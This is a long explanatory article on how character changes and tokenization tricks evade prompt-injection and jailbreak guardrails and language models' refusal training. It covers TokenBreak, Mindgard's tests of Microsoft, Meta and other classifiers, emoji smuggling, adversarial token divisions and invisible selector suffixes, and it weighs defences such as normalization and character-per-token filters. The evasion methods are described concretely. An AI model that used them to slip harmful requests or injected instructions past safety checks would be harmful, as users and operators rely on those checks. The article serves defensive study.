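A WordPiece tokenizer whose vocabulary contains "lottery", "slot", "ter" and "y" splits "slottery" into "slot", "ter" and "y", because it takes the longest match from the left at each step. BERT's version of WordPiece also has separate entries for pieces that start a word and pieces that continue one. Even if it had split "slottery" into "s" and "lottery", the classifier would have received a different token from the one used for the word "lottery" on its own.

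Suppose a Unigram tokenizer assigns probabilities of 0.01 to "s", 0.00003 to "lottery", 0.00004 to "slot", 0.002 to "ter" and 0.01 to "y". It multiplies the probabilities of the pieces to score each split, so "s" + "lottery" scores 3 × 10⁻⁷ and "slot" + "ter" + "y" scores 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The tokenizer picks the first split, which keeps the suspicious word whole after a stray letter. Single letters tend to have high probabilities, so one extra letter lowers the score relatively little, while every additional piece multiplies the score by another small number.

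This outcome depends on the probabilities. If the vocabulary also contained "tery" with a probability of 0.01, the division "slot" + "tery" would score 4 × 10⁻⁷ and be chosen instead. Chester exploited this in his wordings by looking for letters that combine with the next word into something more probable.

HiddenLayer's main example adds one letter to a twelve-letter word and follows the same pattern as the invented example. The byte-pair tokenizer joined the added letter to the next two letters, and WordPiece joined it to the next three. Evans and colleagues report that only Unigram kept the original word's first eleven letters together in one token.

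### Which classifiers failed

The HiddenLayer team first noticed the effect in a prompt injection classifier. They then automated the changes and ran many sample prompts through classifiers from Hugging Face, including some that detect toxic comments and spam. The results divided clearly by model family, a group of models built on the same base design.

| Model family | Tokenizer | Result |
|---|---|---|
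| BERT | WordPiece | susceptible |
| DistilBERT | WordPiece | susceptible in every case |
| RoBERTa | byte-pair encoding | susceptible |
| DeBERTa-v2 | Unigram | not susceptible |
| DeBERTa-v3 | Unigram | not susceptible |

The company's post summarizes a longer white paper and doesn't give the number of models or prompts tested for these entries, so it is hard to judge from the post how much testing "in every case" is based on.

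Evans and colleagues also checked whether the altered text still works on its target, which many tests of filters omit. They altered three prompts that a classifier with a byte-pair tokenizer had detected. The classifier missed all three altered versions, and the language model handled them in the same way as the originals, so it could still interpret the altered words. But they add that the prompts led to no undesirable output or action, so none was a successful attack on the language model. Spam and abuse are aimed at people, so they only need to get past the classifier.

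### Does the tokenizer predict the weakness?

Evans and colleagues write that they could accurately predict from a model's family whether TokenBreak would work on it. They conclude that companies should choose classifiers with Unigram tokenizers. The worked example makes their explanation plausible, and no result in the table contradicts it.

However, the table can't separate the tokenizer's effect from those of other differences between the models. Both resistant families are versions of DeBERTa, which handles word positions differently from BERT and RoBERTa. They also have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, compared with about 30,000 for BERT and 50,000 for RoBERTa, and a larger vocabulary by itself changes where words are split. Any of these differences could have contributed, and predicting the result for another DeBERTa model does not test which one did. A test on a classifier built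 on ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT with a Unigram tokenizer and a small vocabulary, would be more informative. A comparison of two classifiers with the same design and training examples, one with each kind of tokenizer, would be better still.

A classifier trained on enough misspelled attacks can also learn that "slot" followed by "tery" is suspicious. Retraining helped Gröndahl and colleagues' word-based classifiers recover much of their performance on randomly split words, even though they still divided text the same way. Two classifiers from the same family can therefore perform quite differently, depending on their training data.

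Prompt Guard is the clearest evidence that a Unigram tokenizer does not make a filter safe in general. Meta built the first version on mDeBERTa-v3, which belongs to a family that HiddenLayer lists as resistant, yet spacing out the letters defeated it in 449 of 450 cases. When every letter stands alone, a Unigram tokenizer has no whole words to select. The second version deletes the spaces and still uses Unigram, but Chester misled it by shifting the boundaries between words. HiddenLayer's claim may well hold for letters added to a word, but a developer can infer very little from the tokenizer type about other attacks.

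HiddenLayer also has a commercial interest in the claim. Its post recommends the company's own product, which scans a model to determine its family, and knowing the family is more useful if it predicts a weakness. This interest makes an independent test more valuable, but it is no reason to reject the finding, which anyone can check on public models. *Tokenization Attacks on LLMs* (Yeung, 2026), a HiddenLayer overview published in May 2026 by one of TokenBreak's authors, still lists TokenBreak among the ways of attacking tokenizers.

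### Better cuts, or a count of them

To switch to a Unigram tokenizer, an operator has to choose a different classifier or train a new one, because a classifier's learned values are tied to its own tokenizer's numbered tokens. The researchers' other suggestions, according to The Hacker News, include training on examples of such tricks and logging misclassified messages to look for patterns.

TokenBreak also proposes an added layer of protection, and its explanation of the attack suggests how this layer can help an existing classifier. A Unigram tokenizer first splits "slottery" into "s" and "lottery". The layer passes these pieces on as separate words, so the classifier's own tokenizer finds "lottery" in its vocabulary. This also tests the explanation, because the layer changes how the text is split but not the classifier, so if detection recovers, the splitting caused the failure. The drawback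 would be that harmless words are split too, such as "cartoon" into "car" and "toon", so a fair evaluation has to count false alarms on ordinary text as well as the attacks caught.

Another approach keeps the tokenizer unchanged and measures how it splits the text. In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) propose a filter that divides the number of characters in a message by its number of tokens. Tokenizers learn long pieces for common words, so ordinary text averages more characters per token than disguised text. In one of their examples, a passage of 613 characters takes 128 tokens in plain English, or 4.8 characters per token. When each letter is shifted three places along the alphabet, the same passage takes 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters per token.

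The two researchers, who work at the software company JFrog, tested this on about 20,000 English prompts and five disguised versions of each, including reversed text and letters replaced by digits. They chose the best threshold for each of four tokenizers, which was 2.92 for GPT-4o's. Accuracy was at least 99.1% for every tokenizer and every disguise. The method adds almost no computation, because the service has to divide the text into tokens anyway. If a text mixes plain and disguised parts, the filter can check it a few tokens at a time.

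Ordinary text in other scripts can also have a low average. Zychlinski and Kainan found that the method was much worse at telling disguised English from Chinese or Arabic, so they added a second tokenizer to recognize such languages first. Their ordinary prompts were all in English. A message full of part numbers or abbreviations might also cause false alarms.

They did not test spaced-out letters or single added letters, but simple arithmetic suggests how the filter would handle them. "B r e a d" has nine characters, counting the spaces, and a typical tokenizer splits it into five tokens. That is 1.8 characters per token, well below the threshold, so the filter would probably have caught the 450 prompts that Prompt Guard missed. Split into tokens as in the earlier example, "won the slottery today" has 22 characters in five tokens, or 4.4 per token, and the filter would let it pass as ordinary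 English.

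## Character changes against commercial and open guardrails

Anyone can download and inspect Prompt Guard, but Microsoft runs its main guardrails as an online service, so outside testers can only submit text and see the verdict. Mindgard, an AI security testing company that grew out of Lancaster University in England, tested two of Microsoft's filters this way in early 2024 and compared six guardrails from five companies a year later. The two studies cover many more kinds of character change than the tests of Prompt Guard and TokenBreak, but they largely don't establish what a language model does with the text that gets through.

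### Microsoft's filters in early 2024

Azure AI Content Safety lets developers screen text before it reaches a language model. One of its filters, AI Text Moderation, scores the severity of harmful content, such as hate speech, in four categories. Another, Prompt Shield, returns a yes-or-no result for whether a text is a jailbreak or a prompt injection. According to Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, customers who ran a language model through Azure got Text Moderation automatically but had to switch on Prompt Shield themselves.

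Mindgard tested Text Moderation on 1,000 posts from a white supremacist forum, of which 109 were hate speech and the rest harmless. It counted an evasion when the severity score fell below 4. It tested Prompt Shield on an unstated number of jailbreak prompts and counted an evasion when the verdict changed to harmless.

Mindgard altered characters in five ways. It added accents to letters, swapped in lookalikes such as 0 for O, replaced letters with digits (as in "br3ad"), put extra spaces between characters, and inserted zero-width spaces. It also tried seven published methods that find the words that most influence a classifier's decision and then misspell or replace them.

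| Filter | Detection before changes | Effect of character changes | Effect of word changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Text Moderation | 90% | down by 83.05% to 100% | down by up to 58.49% |
| Prompt Shield | 89.03% | down by 78.24% to 100% for four changes, up by 12.32% for zero-width spaces | down by 5.13% to 12.82% |

For Prompt Shield, at least, the changes are percentages of the original detection rate, not percentage points. For zero-width spaces, adding 12.32 points to 89.03% would give more than 100%, while increasing 89.03% by 12.32% of itself gives 100%. Prompt Shield therefore caught every jailbreak that contained zero-width spaces. By the same calculation, it still caught 19.37% of jailbreaks after the least effective of the other four changes. Jailbreaks with spaces between the characters got past it every time, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Security vulnerabilities detected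 in Microsoft’s Azure AI system filters*, which reproduces Mindgard's press release.

The press release gives different figures for what remained, 7% for Prompt Shield and 19.37% for Text Moderation. It probably swapped the two filters, because Mindgard's other numbers work out to exactly 19.37% for Prompt Shield. It also sometimes calls Microsoft's product "Prompt Guard", which is the name of Meta's classifier. Whichever figures are right, both filters lost most of their detections to changes that need no technical skill.

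Prompt Shield may have learned to treat invisible characters inside words as a sign of an attack, which would explain why zero-width spaces helped it detect attacks. But Mindgard reported no results for harmless text with the same characters. If Prompt Shield was reacting to the characters alone, it might also have flagged ordinary Thai or Khmer text.

The 90% for Text Moderation is probably Mindgard's detection rate among the 109 hateful posts, not accuracy over all 1,000 posts. An accuracy of 0% over the whole set would require the filter to flag every harmless post as well as miss all the hate speech. If the 90% did mean overall accuracy, it would be almost worthless, since a filter that flagged nothing would score 89.1%. The results also depend on the cut-off score of 4. A post that scored just below it counted as an evasion, although a customer with a stricter threshold would still have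 blocked it.

### Microsoft's reply

Mindgard reported the weakness in Text Moderation to Microsoft on 4 March 2024 and the one in Prompt Shield on 6 June. By 18 June Microsoft had rated the issue moderate and said fixes would come with later updates. Mindgard writes that Microsoft had deployed stronger mitigations by October, which SecurityInfoWatch describes as a mixture of outright fixes and better detection. Neither account gives a detection rate after the changes, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

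In CSO's *Security researchers circumvent Microsoft Azure AI Content Safety*, Microsoft confirmed that it had strengthened the filters but played down the problem. It said the behavior involved a small number of prompts, was limited to the user's own session, and would not affect people who used the service as intended. It also pointed to other protections besides Prompt Shield. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's chief executive and a professor at Lancaster, replied that Microsoft's security response center had classified the findings as vulnerabilities. In his view, a filter with repeatable ways around it does not work as described, even if this applies to only a few prompts.

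In its severity classification for AI systems, Microsoft rates an altered input by the damage it causes. The rating is critical if an attacker can take another user's data, or act in that user's name, without that user doing anything. Harmful content falls under a separate heading and gets no severity rating. By this standard, a user who jailbreaks a chatbot in his own session has not attacked another customer, although the answer may help him harm someone else.

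This defence is weaker for prompt injection, which Prompt Shield is also meant to catch, because the session in such an attack belongs to the victim. Mindgard tested only jailbreaks, so its results do not show how often altered characters would have hidden an injection in a document or email. Four simple changes each removed more than three quarters of Prompt Shield's detections, which is also hard to reconcile with Microsoft's phrase "small number of prompts" unless the company meant the prompts that customers actually send.

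### Six guardrails and twelve changes

The larger study, *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, April 2025), tested six systems. All five researchers were at Lancaster University, and four, including Garraghan, were also at Mindgard. A retitled version, *Bypassing LLM Guardrails*, appeared at a workshop on language-model security that August.

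The six systems were Microsoft's Prompt Shield, Meta's Prompt Guard, Nvidia's NeMo Guard, two versions of a classifier from Protect AI, and a classifier from Vijil. The researchers could examine the internals of every guardrail except Microsoft's. Robust Intelligence had already defeated Prompt Guard by spacing out letters.

The researchers tested both prompt injections and jailbreaks, and compared twelve character changes. These included the five from 2024, upside-down text, tag characters, and "emoji smuggling", which hides text in variation selectors behind an emoji. The study measures attack success rate against the guardrail, so a success means that the classifier missed an altered prompt, not that a chatbot answered it. The researchers also released the original and altered prompts, labelled with the change applied, so that others could repeat the test.

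Mindgard's *Outsmarting AI Guardrails with Invisible Characters and Adversarial Prompts*, a summary of the study, reports that every guardrail had significant weaknesses and none did best against every kind of attack. Emoji smuggling completely evaded several, including Prompt Shield and the second Protect AI classifier. Tag characters, zero-width characters and homoglyphs also routinely fooled classifiers. In the 2024 test, by contrast, zero-width spaces had made Prompt Shield more likely to raise an alarm, so an operator can't assume that a change that triggers one guardrail will trigger another, or a later version of the same one.

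Mindgard explains that the complete evasions occur because the guardrail's tokenizer deletes the text hidden behind the emoji before the classifier runs. The classifier receives only an ordinary emoji and correctly labels it harmless. The language model may still receive the hidden text, since all six tokenizers in Gao and colleagues' test kept these characters. Any hidden message would pass in the same way, whatever its content. The 100% score therefore reflects how the tokenizer treats these characters, and training the classifier on more attacks would not lower it. Mindgard gives the same reason for the success of tag characters. For Prompt Shield, this explanation is an inference, because the researchers could see only its verdicts.

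### Whether the model answers

Mindgard states that language models could still read hidden text and homoglyphs. In the study itself, however, Hackett and colleagues list as a limitation that they did not rigorously test whether the altered prompts still worked. The scores are therefore upper limits on what an attacker could achieve. The 2024 test had the same limitation. ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo was running behind Microsoft's filters, but the published results cover only the filters' decisions, and the posts, copied from a forum, contained no request for a chatbot to fulfil.

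The real success rate probably falls further below the limit for some changes than for others. Digits in place of letters and added accents are common in ordinary writing, so a large model should have little trouble with "br3ad". Emoji smuggling is harder for models to read, since Gemini needed an explanation of the code in FireTail's test, and the models in Graves's study rarely followed invisible text without help. An attacker who has to explain the code in plain letters also gives the guardrail text it can check. Emoji smuggling could therefore be one of the least useful changes for a jailbreak, despite its perfect evasion score.

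*Overflip*, a study from September 2026, shows how much the choice of measure matters. *Overflip* (2026) compares three ways of rearranging or extending a whole prompt, using Meta's Prompt Guard 2 as the guardrail. Unlike Mindgard, it then measured how often the prompts that got through drew a harmful response from two language models. It gives these results:

| Change to the prompt | Guardrail verdicts reversed | Attack success, GPT-4.1 Mini | Attack success, Llama 3.1 8B |
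|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 71 | 41 | 33 |
| Padding | 92 | 28 | 6 |
| Shuffling | 9 | negligible | negligible |

Padding looks like the best attack when the only test is getting past the guardrail. When the model also has to answer, repetition does better, by a wide margin for Llama. *Overflip* attributes this to the incoherent text that padding adds, which makes the request harder for the model to understand, whereas repeating a prompt preserves its meaning. None of these changes alters single characters, but the same reversal could easily occur among Hackett's twelve changes.

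*Overflip* also sorts the models' replies into acceptance, rejection and misinterpretation. This is more informative than a single success rate because it separates prompts that lost their meaning when disguised from those the model may have understood but was trained to refuse. A study of character changes would also need to send the unaltered prompts straight to the model, since old jailbreak prompts often stop working as developers retrain their models. If an unaltered prompt fails even without a filter, it can't be used to test whether a disguise damaged it.

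Contest results support the view that the filter is often not the hardest obstacle. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a challenge in which contestants tried to make an email assistant follow planted instructions. One team ranked five defences by difficulty and found Prompt Shield the easiest to get past, with the help of changes to formatting and white space. The hardest was a language model that judged each message. But getting past a classifier achieved nothing until the team had a prompt that reliably made the assistant use its tools, and finding that prompt was always its first breakthrough.

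### Newer guardrails

No study from 2026 appears to have repeated the twelve changes on current versions of the six guardrails, so Mindgard's scores are best read as a record of 2024 and 2025. Microsoft has changed its product's name and defences. According to a notice on its page *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* (2025), last updated in August 2026, the service is now part of Foundry Control Plane. Microsoft says it regularly adds defences against new types of attack.

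*Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) tested guardrails, including Prompt Guard and its successor, Prompt Guard 2, on 4,000 prompts for each type of attack, made by combining 100 harmful requests with 40 jailbreak wordings. On encoded text and one other type of attack, Prompt Guard 2 detected only 2% to 23% of prompts. This was far less than the first version detected, although Prompt Guard 2 scores better on standard benchmarks. A benchmark made up mostly of familiar attacks would not show the drop on encoded text. The first version caught just 41% of harmful requests in plain wording, which suggests that it recognized the typical form of a jailbreak more than the harm in it.

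Guardrails other than those Mindgard tested have similar weaknesses. *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that simple changes to the input could evade most of the guardrail models it examined. Adding a single token chosen to mislead the classifier worked 44.5% of the time on average.

The obvious response is to train a guardrail on altered text. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) describes a compact guardrail for Russian and English that was trained this way, and reports error rates for requests with changed capitalization. The test set for altered text contained no English.

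| Requests | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| All lowercase | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| All capitals | 17.3% | 7.0% |
| Random capitals | 19.3% | 13.6% |

Random capitals weakened the guardrail most, even though the training data included 6,163 examples of them. The guardrail missed more than three times as many harmful requests as before, and it flagged nearly a fifth of the harmless ones. A study that counts only evasions would overlook these false alarms, which affect ordinary users who type with caps lock on. The developers also trained the guardrail on 6,479 examples with zero-width characters, and on smaller numbers with digits for letters and phonetic spellings, but left all three out of the test. The results therefore don't show whether training helped against the changes Mindgard had used.

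Training may also fail because the guardrail can already read the text. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) tested this in two other guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard. It used a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's internal values as input, to estimate whether a guardrail had recovered the content of an altered prompt. Both guardrails blocked most harmful prompts with zero-width characters. But for about 8 in 100 such prompts with Llama Guard 3, and 7 in 100 with WildGuard, the probe indicated that the guardrail had recovered the harmful content and still let it through. These estimates are very uncertain, with ranges of 2 to 16 and 2 to 14. For homoglyphs, the estimates were about 3 and 4 in 100, and the true figure could be zero.

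In those cases, dividing the text into tokens more cleanly would not have been enough, because the guardrail failed after interpreting it. The probe can't show at which stage the guardrail failed for every disguise. Neither guardrail blocked more than 2 in 100 prompts in any real cipher, and *Unread or Unenforced?* treats whether they deciphered any of those prompts as unmeasured.

### Guardrails as one layer

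In *Jailbreaking is (mostly) simpler than you think* (2025), Microsoft presents its filters as an additional layer that can reduce the risk from jailbreaks, including for models with other weaknesses. It does not claim that they can stop every attack alone. Mindgard similarly concludes from its results that operators should not rely on a single classifier. It advises them to monitor how their systems behave in use and to test them regularly with different kinds of evasion. The advice is sound, though Mindgard sells such testing. Mindgard reports that Microsoft and Nvidia acknowledged the problems it found, and that all the companies agreed to publication.

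Meta's case for running Prompt Guard despite its gaps is stronger if the tricks that defeat the classifier also confuse the model it protects, as padding did in *Overflip*. Even then, the operator can't assume that text which passes the classifier is safe for an agent that can send email or run code.

An additional filter helps more if it doesn't miss the same attacks as the first. Two filters that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss only 4% if their mistakes were unrelated. But if both tokenizers delete text hidden behind an emoji, both filters miss all of it. Emoji smuggling defeated products from different companies in Mindgard's test, so guardrails from two suppliers may still miss the same attacks. A simple check for hidden characters in the original message, before any tokenizer removes them, would fail on different texts, as would a filter on the model's answer.

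## When the target is the model's own refusal

A disguised request that gets past the guardrails still faces a language model trained to refuse such requests. If the model answers anyway, the cause must be something other than a mismatch between two tokenizers.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed an explanation called mismatched generalization. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous and varied collection that includes misspellings, many scripts, computer code and odd encodings. The developer then teaches it to refuse, using far fewer examples, probably most of them in ordinary writing. The model may therefore understand forms of text that its refusals don't cover.

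Wei and colleagues' main example is Base64, a standard way of writing data in letters, digits and a few signs, which turns "bread" into "YnJlYWQ=". Claude v1.3, a model from spring 2023, refused a question about tools for cutting down a stop sign but answered it when it was written in Base64. Wei and colleagues thought it likely that large models had picked up Base64 in pretraining and that their safety training contained nothing so unnatural. This remains a hypothesis, because the companies have not published their training data. Wei and colleagues also report success on over 96% of the prompts they tested, but that figure doesn't measure the effect of encoding alone, because it also covers attacks that set a model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse.

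An experiment can test the hypothesis. If it is right, a model that can't read an encoding should neither refuse nor help, while a model that can read it should refuse less often in that encoding than in plain text. Adding refusals in that encoding to the second model's training should remove that difference.

### Styled alphabets in 2024

In *Impact of Non-Standard Unicode Characters on Security and Comprehension*, Daniel and Pal (2024) tested 15 models of the time with 38 character sets, including mathematical bold, circled letters, upside-down text, styled Greek, half-width Japanese characters and Braille.

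Many models could not read even the question "Can you understand me?" when it was written in these characters. Their mistakes often reflected where the characters normally occur. Llama 2 mistook the question for one about linear algebra when it was written in the double-struck letters used in set theory. Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, responded with a list of countries when the question was written in the letters that make up flag emoji. GPT-3.5 treated most styles as a request for Python code, and Daniel and Pal could not explain why.

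For each model and character set, they recorded a jailbreak, a hallucination (an incorrect or misleading reply) or a comprehension error. The table shows seven of the models.

| Model | Jailbreaks | Hallucinations | Comprehension errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 1 | 16 | 21 |
| Llama 2 70B | 1 | 6 | 31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 28 | 6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 25 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27 | 10 | 1 |
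| GPT-4 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35 | 2 | 1 |

The counts appear to fit the hypothesis well. Phi-3 Mini and Llama 2 mostly failed to read the text and were almost never jailbroken, while the models that read it best had the most jailbreaks. Daniel and Pal noted this link but warned that it might be only a correlation.

The scoring also weakens the link. The three counts always add up to 38, so the table has no category for requests that a model understood and refused. A model with few reading failures automatically gets a high jailbreak count. Claude 3 Opus has the highest jailbreak count, although Daniel and Pal describe it as relatively the best of the leading models at resisting prompts written in a single style. Wei and colleagues had avoided this problem by recording refusals, on-topic answers and unclear replies separately.

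Most of the jailbreaks that Daniel and Pal illustrate leak the system prompt, and some produce misinformation about a flat earth. Keeping a system prompt secret usually means obeying the operator, and a model may learn to do that differently from how it learns to refuse dangerous requests. Testing the hypothesis would require comparing the same request in plain and styled letters. Daniel and Pal report that in many cases the styled version worked where the plain one failed, but they give no count. Their study records how models from 2023 and 2024 behaved, but it is only modest evidence about the cause.

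### One word, many segmentations

*Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) describes a method that changes how a text is divided into tokens without changing any of its characters. Styled letters change both the text and its tokens, and TokenBreak has to alter a word to change how it is divided.

Their harmless example is the word "penguin". Llama 3's tokenizer divides it into "p" and "enguin", but the vocabulary also contains "peng" and "uin", which together spell the same word. Seven letters have six gaps, and each gap can be cut or not, so there are 2⁶ = 64 ways to divide the word. The vocabulary lacks the pieces for some of them, but a whole sentence still has an enormous number of valid divisions.

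A user who can send only text can't choose how a word is split into tokens. The service's tokenizer follows fixed rules, so "penguin" always becomes "p" and "enguin". Typing "peng uin" wouldn't help, because the space changes the text. To submit "peng" and "uin" as halves of an unbroken word, a user has to pass the token numbers directly to the network, which anyone running an open model on their own computer can do.

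Geh and colleagues first tested whether models still understand text split into tokens in unusual ways. They asked versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 with one to seven billion parameters 15 harmless multiple-choice questions, such as what the capital of France is. They measured each split's distance from the usual one by counting the tokens that didn't appear in the usual one, and tried 128 splits at each distance. Accuracy fell gradually as the distance grew. According to Geh and colleagues, the models had learned from only one split of each string, so their understanding had carried over to splits they hadn't been trained on.

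The researchers then tested harmful requests and scored the replies with StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that gives 0 to a refusal or a useless answer and up to 1 to a relevant answer. The table gives average scores for three collections of requests. Each cell shows the score for the usual division first, then the score for a division the researchers found by searching for one that made a compliant answer more likely.

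| Model | AdvBench | Malicious | Masterkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.023, 0.275 | 0.176, 0.517 | 0.272, 0.451 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.020, 0.150 | 0.042, 0.104 | 0.219, 0.290 |
| OLMo 2 | 0.015, 0.214 | 0.036, 0.238 | 0.231, 0.370 |

All nine scores rose. Each is an average of graded scores, so a score of 0.275 does not mean that 27.5% of attempts succeeded. For Llama 3, changing the division worked better than three older jailbreak methods that add or rewrite visible text. For the other two models, at least one of those methods scored higher on most of the collections.

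A search for divisions that favor a compliant answer can find weaknesses of many kinds, so these scores don't show that refusals generally fail to carry over. Random divisions are a fairer test, and Geh and colleagues tried them on a single harmful request. The usual division tended to have the lowest score. Llama 3's score rose with distance from the usual division and later fell again, perhaps because the model understood the request less well. The hypothesis predicts this pattern, since in a middle range a model would still understand the request but refuse it less often. One request is limited evidence, though, and OLMo 2's score seemed to keep rising.

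Geh and colleagues give an explanation close to the one in *Jailbroken*. Pretraining is so extensive that the model can understand a word under many of its divisions, while safety training uses too little data for refusals to extend as far. They suggest that developers may have to make safety part of pretraining, but they did not train a model this way. If their explanation is right, adding unusual divisions to the existing safety training might also help and would take less work.

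The same divisions weakened two guardrails. On AdvBench, the share of harmful requests that Llama Guard missed rose from 3.27% with the usual division to 16.15%, and ShieldGemma's share rose from 53.27% to 63.27%. Both results assume that the guardrail receives the attacker's token numbers. A guardrail that receives text and runs its own tokenizer would get the usual division.

A service that accepts token numbers can protect itself by converting them back into text and running the tokenizer again. Geh and colleagues doubt that this is a complete solution, because different token numbers can stand for the same text, as 309,862 pairs do in Llama 3. The conversion can therefore lose the exact numbers the user sent, but the model still receives the standard division of the text into tokens, so it's hard to see how the attack would still work. Accepting only text also blocks the attack, but it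 prevents customers from working with tokens directly when they need to. Someone running an open model can bypass both measures.

### An invisible suffix and its control

The 2025 study by Gao and colleagues also left the wording of the requests unchanged. They added a long run of variation selectors to the end of each of 50 harmful questions. The questions stayed in plain letters and looked the same on screen. The selectors were there only to change the model's reply, whereas in emoji smuggling they spell out a hidden message.

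A GPT-4 model rated the replies from 1 to 10, and only a 10 counted as a success. The table gives the attack success rate for the unmodified question, the question with random selectors, and the question with selectors chosen to work against the model being tested.

| Model | Unmodified | Random selectors | Chosen selectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B v1.5 | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
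| Llama 3.1 Instruct 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 12% | 28% | 100% |

The random selectors are a control for whether strange characters alone are enough to switch off a refusal. On Llama 3.1 they never worked, while chosen ones succeeded for 40 of the 50 questions, so most of the effect depends on which selectors the attacker uses and in what order. Mismatched generalization could explain the smaller rises from random selectors in Vicuna and Mistral, of eight questions each, but it doesn't explain the rest. The success rates also allow for repeated attempts at a question, and the study does not make clear whether the controls had equally many.

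A further experiment suggests that the suffix steers the start of the model's reply in general, rather than only exploiting a gap in refusal training. Gao and colleagues gave the models a sentence to classify as positive or negative, followed by a visible order to ignore that task and check a message for spam. Neither task was harmful, so the models had no reason to refuse. With chosen selectors, all four models carried out the second task every time. With random selectors, Vicuna did so in 56% of cases and Mistral in 38%, but neither Llama model ever did.

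Gao and colleagues' own analysis is consistent with this. They estimated how much each part of a prompt pushed the model toward starting its reply with "Sure" or "Sorry". In the example they show, the words "how to hack" contributed most to the refusal of the plain question. With the suffix attached, those words had little influence and the invisible characters had much more. They also found that questions with and without the suffix formed separate groups in the models' internal values. This finding is less informative because any long suffix might cause this separation, and they did not include random selectors in the comparison.

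The method needs access to the model's probabilities because, until a suffix works, the text replies are refusals that look much alike and give little sign of whether an attempt is getting closer. The probability that the reply will begin with a compliant word such as "Sure" can rise slightly long before the reply changes. Someone running an open model can read that probability, but many commercial services restrict access to it. Geh and colleagues give this as a limitation of their own method too. Both studies attacked only open models, and Gao and colleagues do not report whether a suffix found on one model works on another.

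Gao and colleagues suggest an output filter or a limit on perplexity, a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, but they tested no defences. A long run of variation selectors should be very improbable. Boreiko et al. (2025), in *An Interpretable N-Gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, adapted popular attacks to a limit of this kind and found lower success rates against modern safety-trained models than earlier work had reported. Attacks that search for effective tokens still did significantly better than recent ones that rely on a language model, so a perplexity limit may reduce such attacks without ending them.

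Stripping the suffix would be simpler, though Gao and colleagues do not discuss it. The suffix consists entirely of variation selectors, so a program that deletes selectors wherever they have no effect on the preceding character removes all of it. The model then receives the original question, for which the success rate was between 0% and 12%. This works only if the service strips the copy that goes to the language model as well as the one that goes to the guardrail.

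### Newer tests and wider training

*Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) provides the most relevant newer evidence on disguised requests. It covers five open models and 2,100 prompts in seven forms. Unlike Daniel and Pal's table, it separates safe handling of a request from failure to understand it. Models still largely understood requests with invisible characters or added emoji, and the effect on harmful answers varied by model. Replacing letters with digits, encoding the text or combining changes reduced harmful answers almost to zero, but models also failed to understand the requests much more often.

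The low rates for encoded text are therefore poor evidence of safety. Invisible characters did not increase harmful answers in every model, which counts against a strong version of the hypothesis, that refusals never carry over to unusual text a model can still read. The study leaves frontier models, the most capable ones, to future work.

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) tests a new method of safety training against disguised harmful requests. The researchers encoded the requests in Base64, shifted each letter 13 places along the alphabet, or removed the vowels, which turns "bread" into "brd". Five open models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, answered an average of 1.3% of these requests before the training and 0.1% after it.

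Missing vowels caused most of the original failures. Llama 3 8B had a failure rate of 9% on text without vowels and 0% on each of the other two disguises. Text without vowels is probably also the easiest of the three for a small model to read. The test did not measure comprehension, so the near-zero rates for Base64 may mean only that these models could not decode it. Failure rates on the two encodings were already too low to improve much, but the average for missing vowels fell from 3.5% to 0.1%, which is a real gain on text that at least some of the models could read.

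*Unvalidated Trust* (2025) describes a "paradox of improvement", in which systems that are better at decoding obfuscated content are often also more likely to act on it. Wei and colleagues had warned in 2023 that larger models might widen the gap between capabilities and safety training unless safety training expanded too. But Gao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 resisted the invisible suffix better than the older Llama 2, and that attacks on it took more attempts to succeed.

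Research on agents, which doesn't involve disguised text, also gives mixed answers about how far safety training carries over. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model trained to respect limits on what it was authorized to do also broke them less often when the researchers reworded them without changing their meaning. But *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) found that models learning from a safe example had much more difficulty with new tasks than models learning from an unsafe one, even when both had learned the original tasks about equally well. Rewording a familiar limit may be a smaller change than introducing a new task. An unfamiliar encoding could be a small change or a large one, depending on how the model represents it internally.

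Daniel and Pal recommended adding artificial examples in unusual characters to safety training, and the hypothesis implies that this should work. However, the guardrail HiveTraceGuard-Pro remained weaker on random capitals even after training on them, which suggests some caution. Researchers could test the idea directly in chat models by giving two copies of the same model identical refusal training, except that one copy would also receive the examples in styled letters. They would then need to try both copies on an encoding that neither had seen in safety training but both could read. They would also need to try harmless requests in the same characters, to check whether the model had merely learned to refuse anything that looks strange.

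## What stripping and normalizing remove, and what they damage

Training a guardrail or a model to handle unusual characters takes many examples, and the training may not carry over to new evasion methods. An operator can instead convert the characters before the text reaches either one. Conversion follows fixed rules and takes little computation. But each type of character needs its own rule, and most of the characters that evaders use also have an ordinary purpose in some language.

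### What each operation changes

The Unicode Consortium defines standard forms of text so that programs can match strings encoded differently. NFC, the mildest, merges only encodings that the standard treats as fully equivalent. For example, an é can be one code point or an e followed by a separate accent, and NFC turns both into the single code point.

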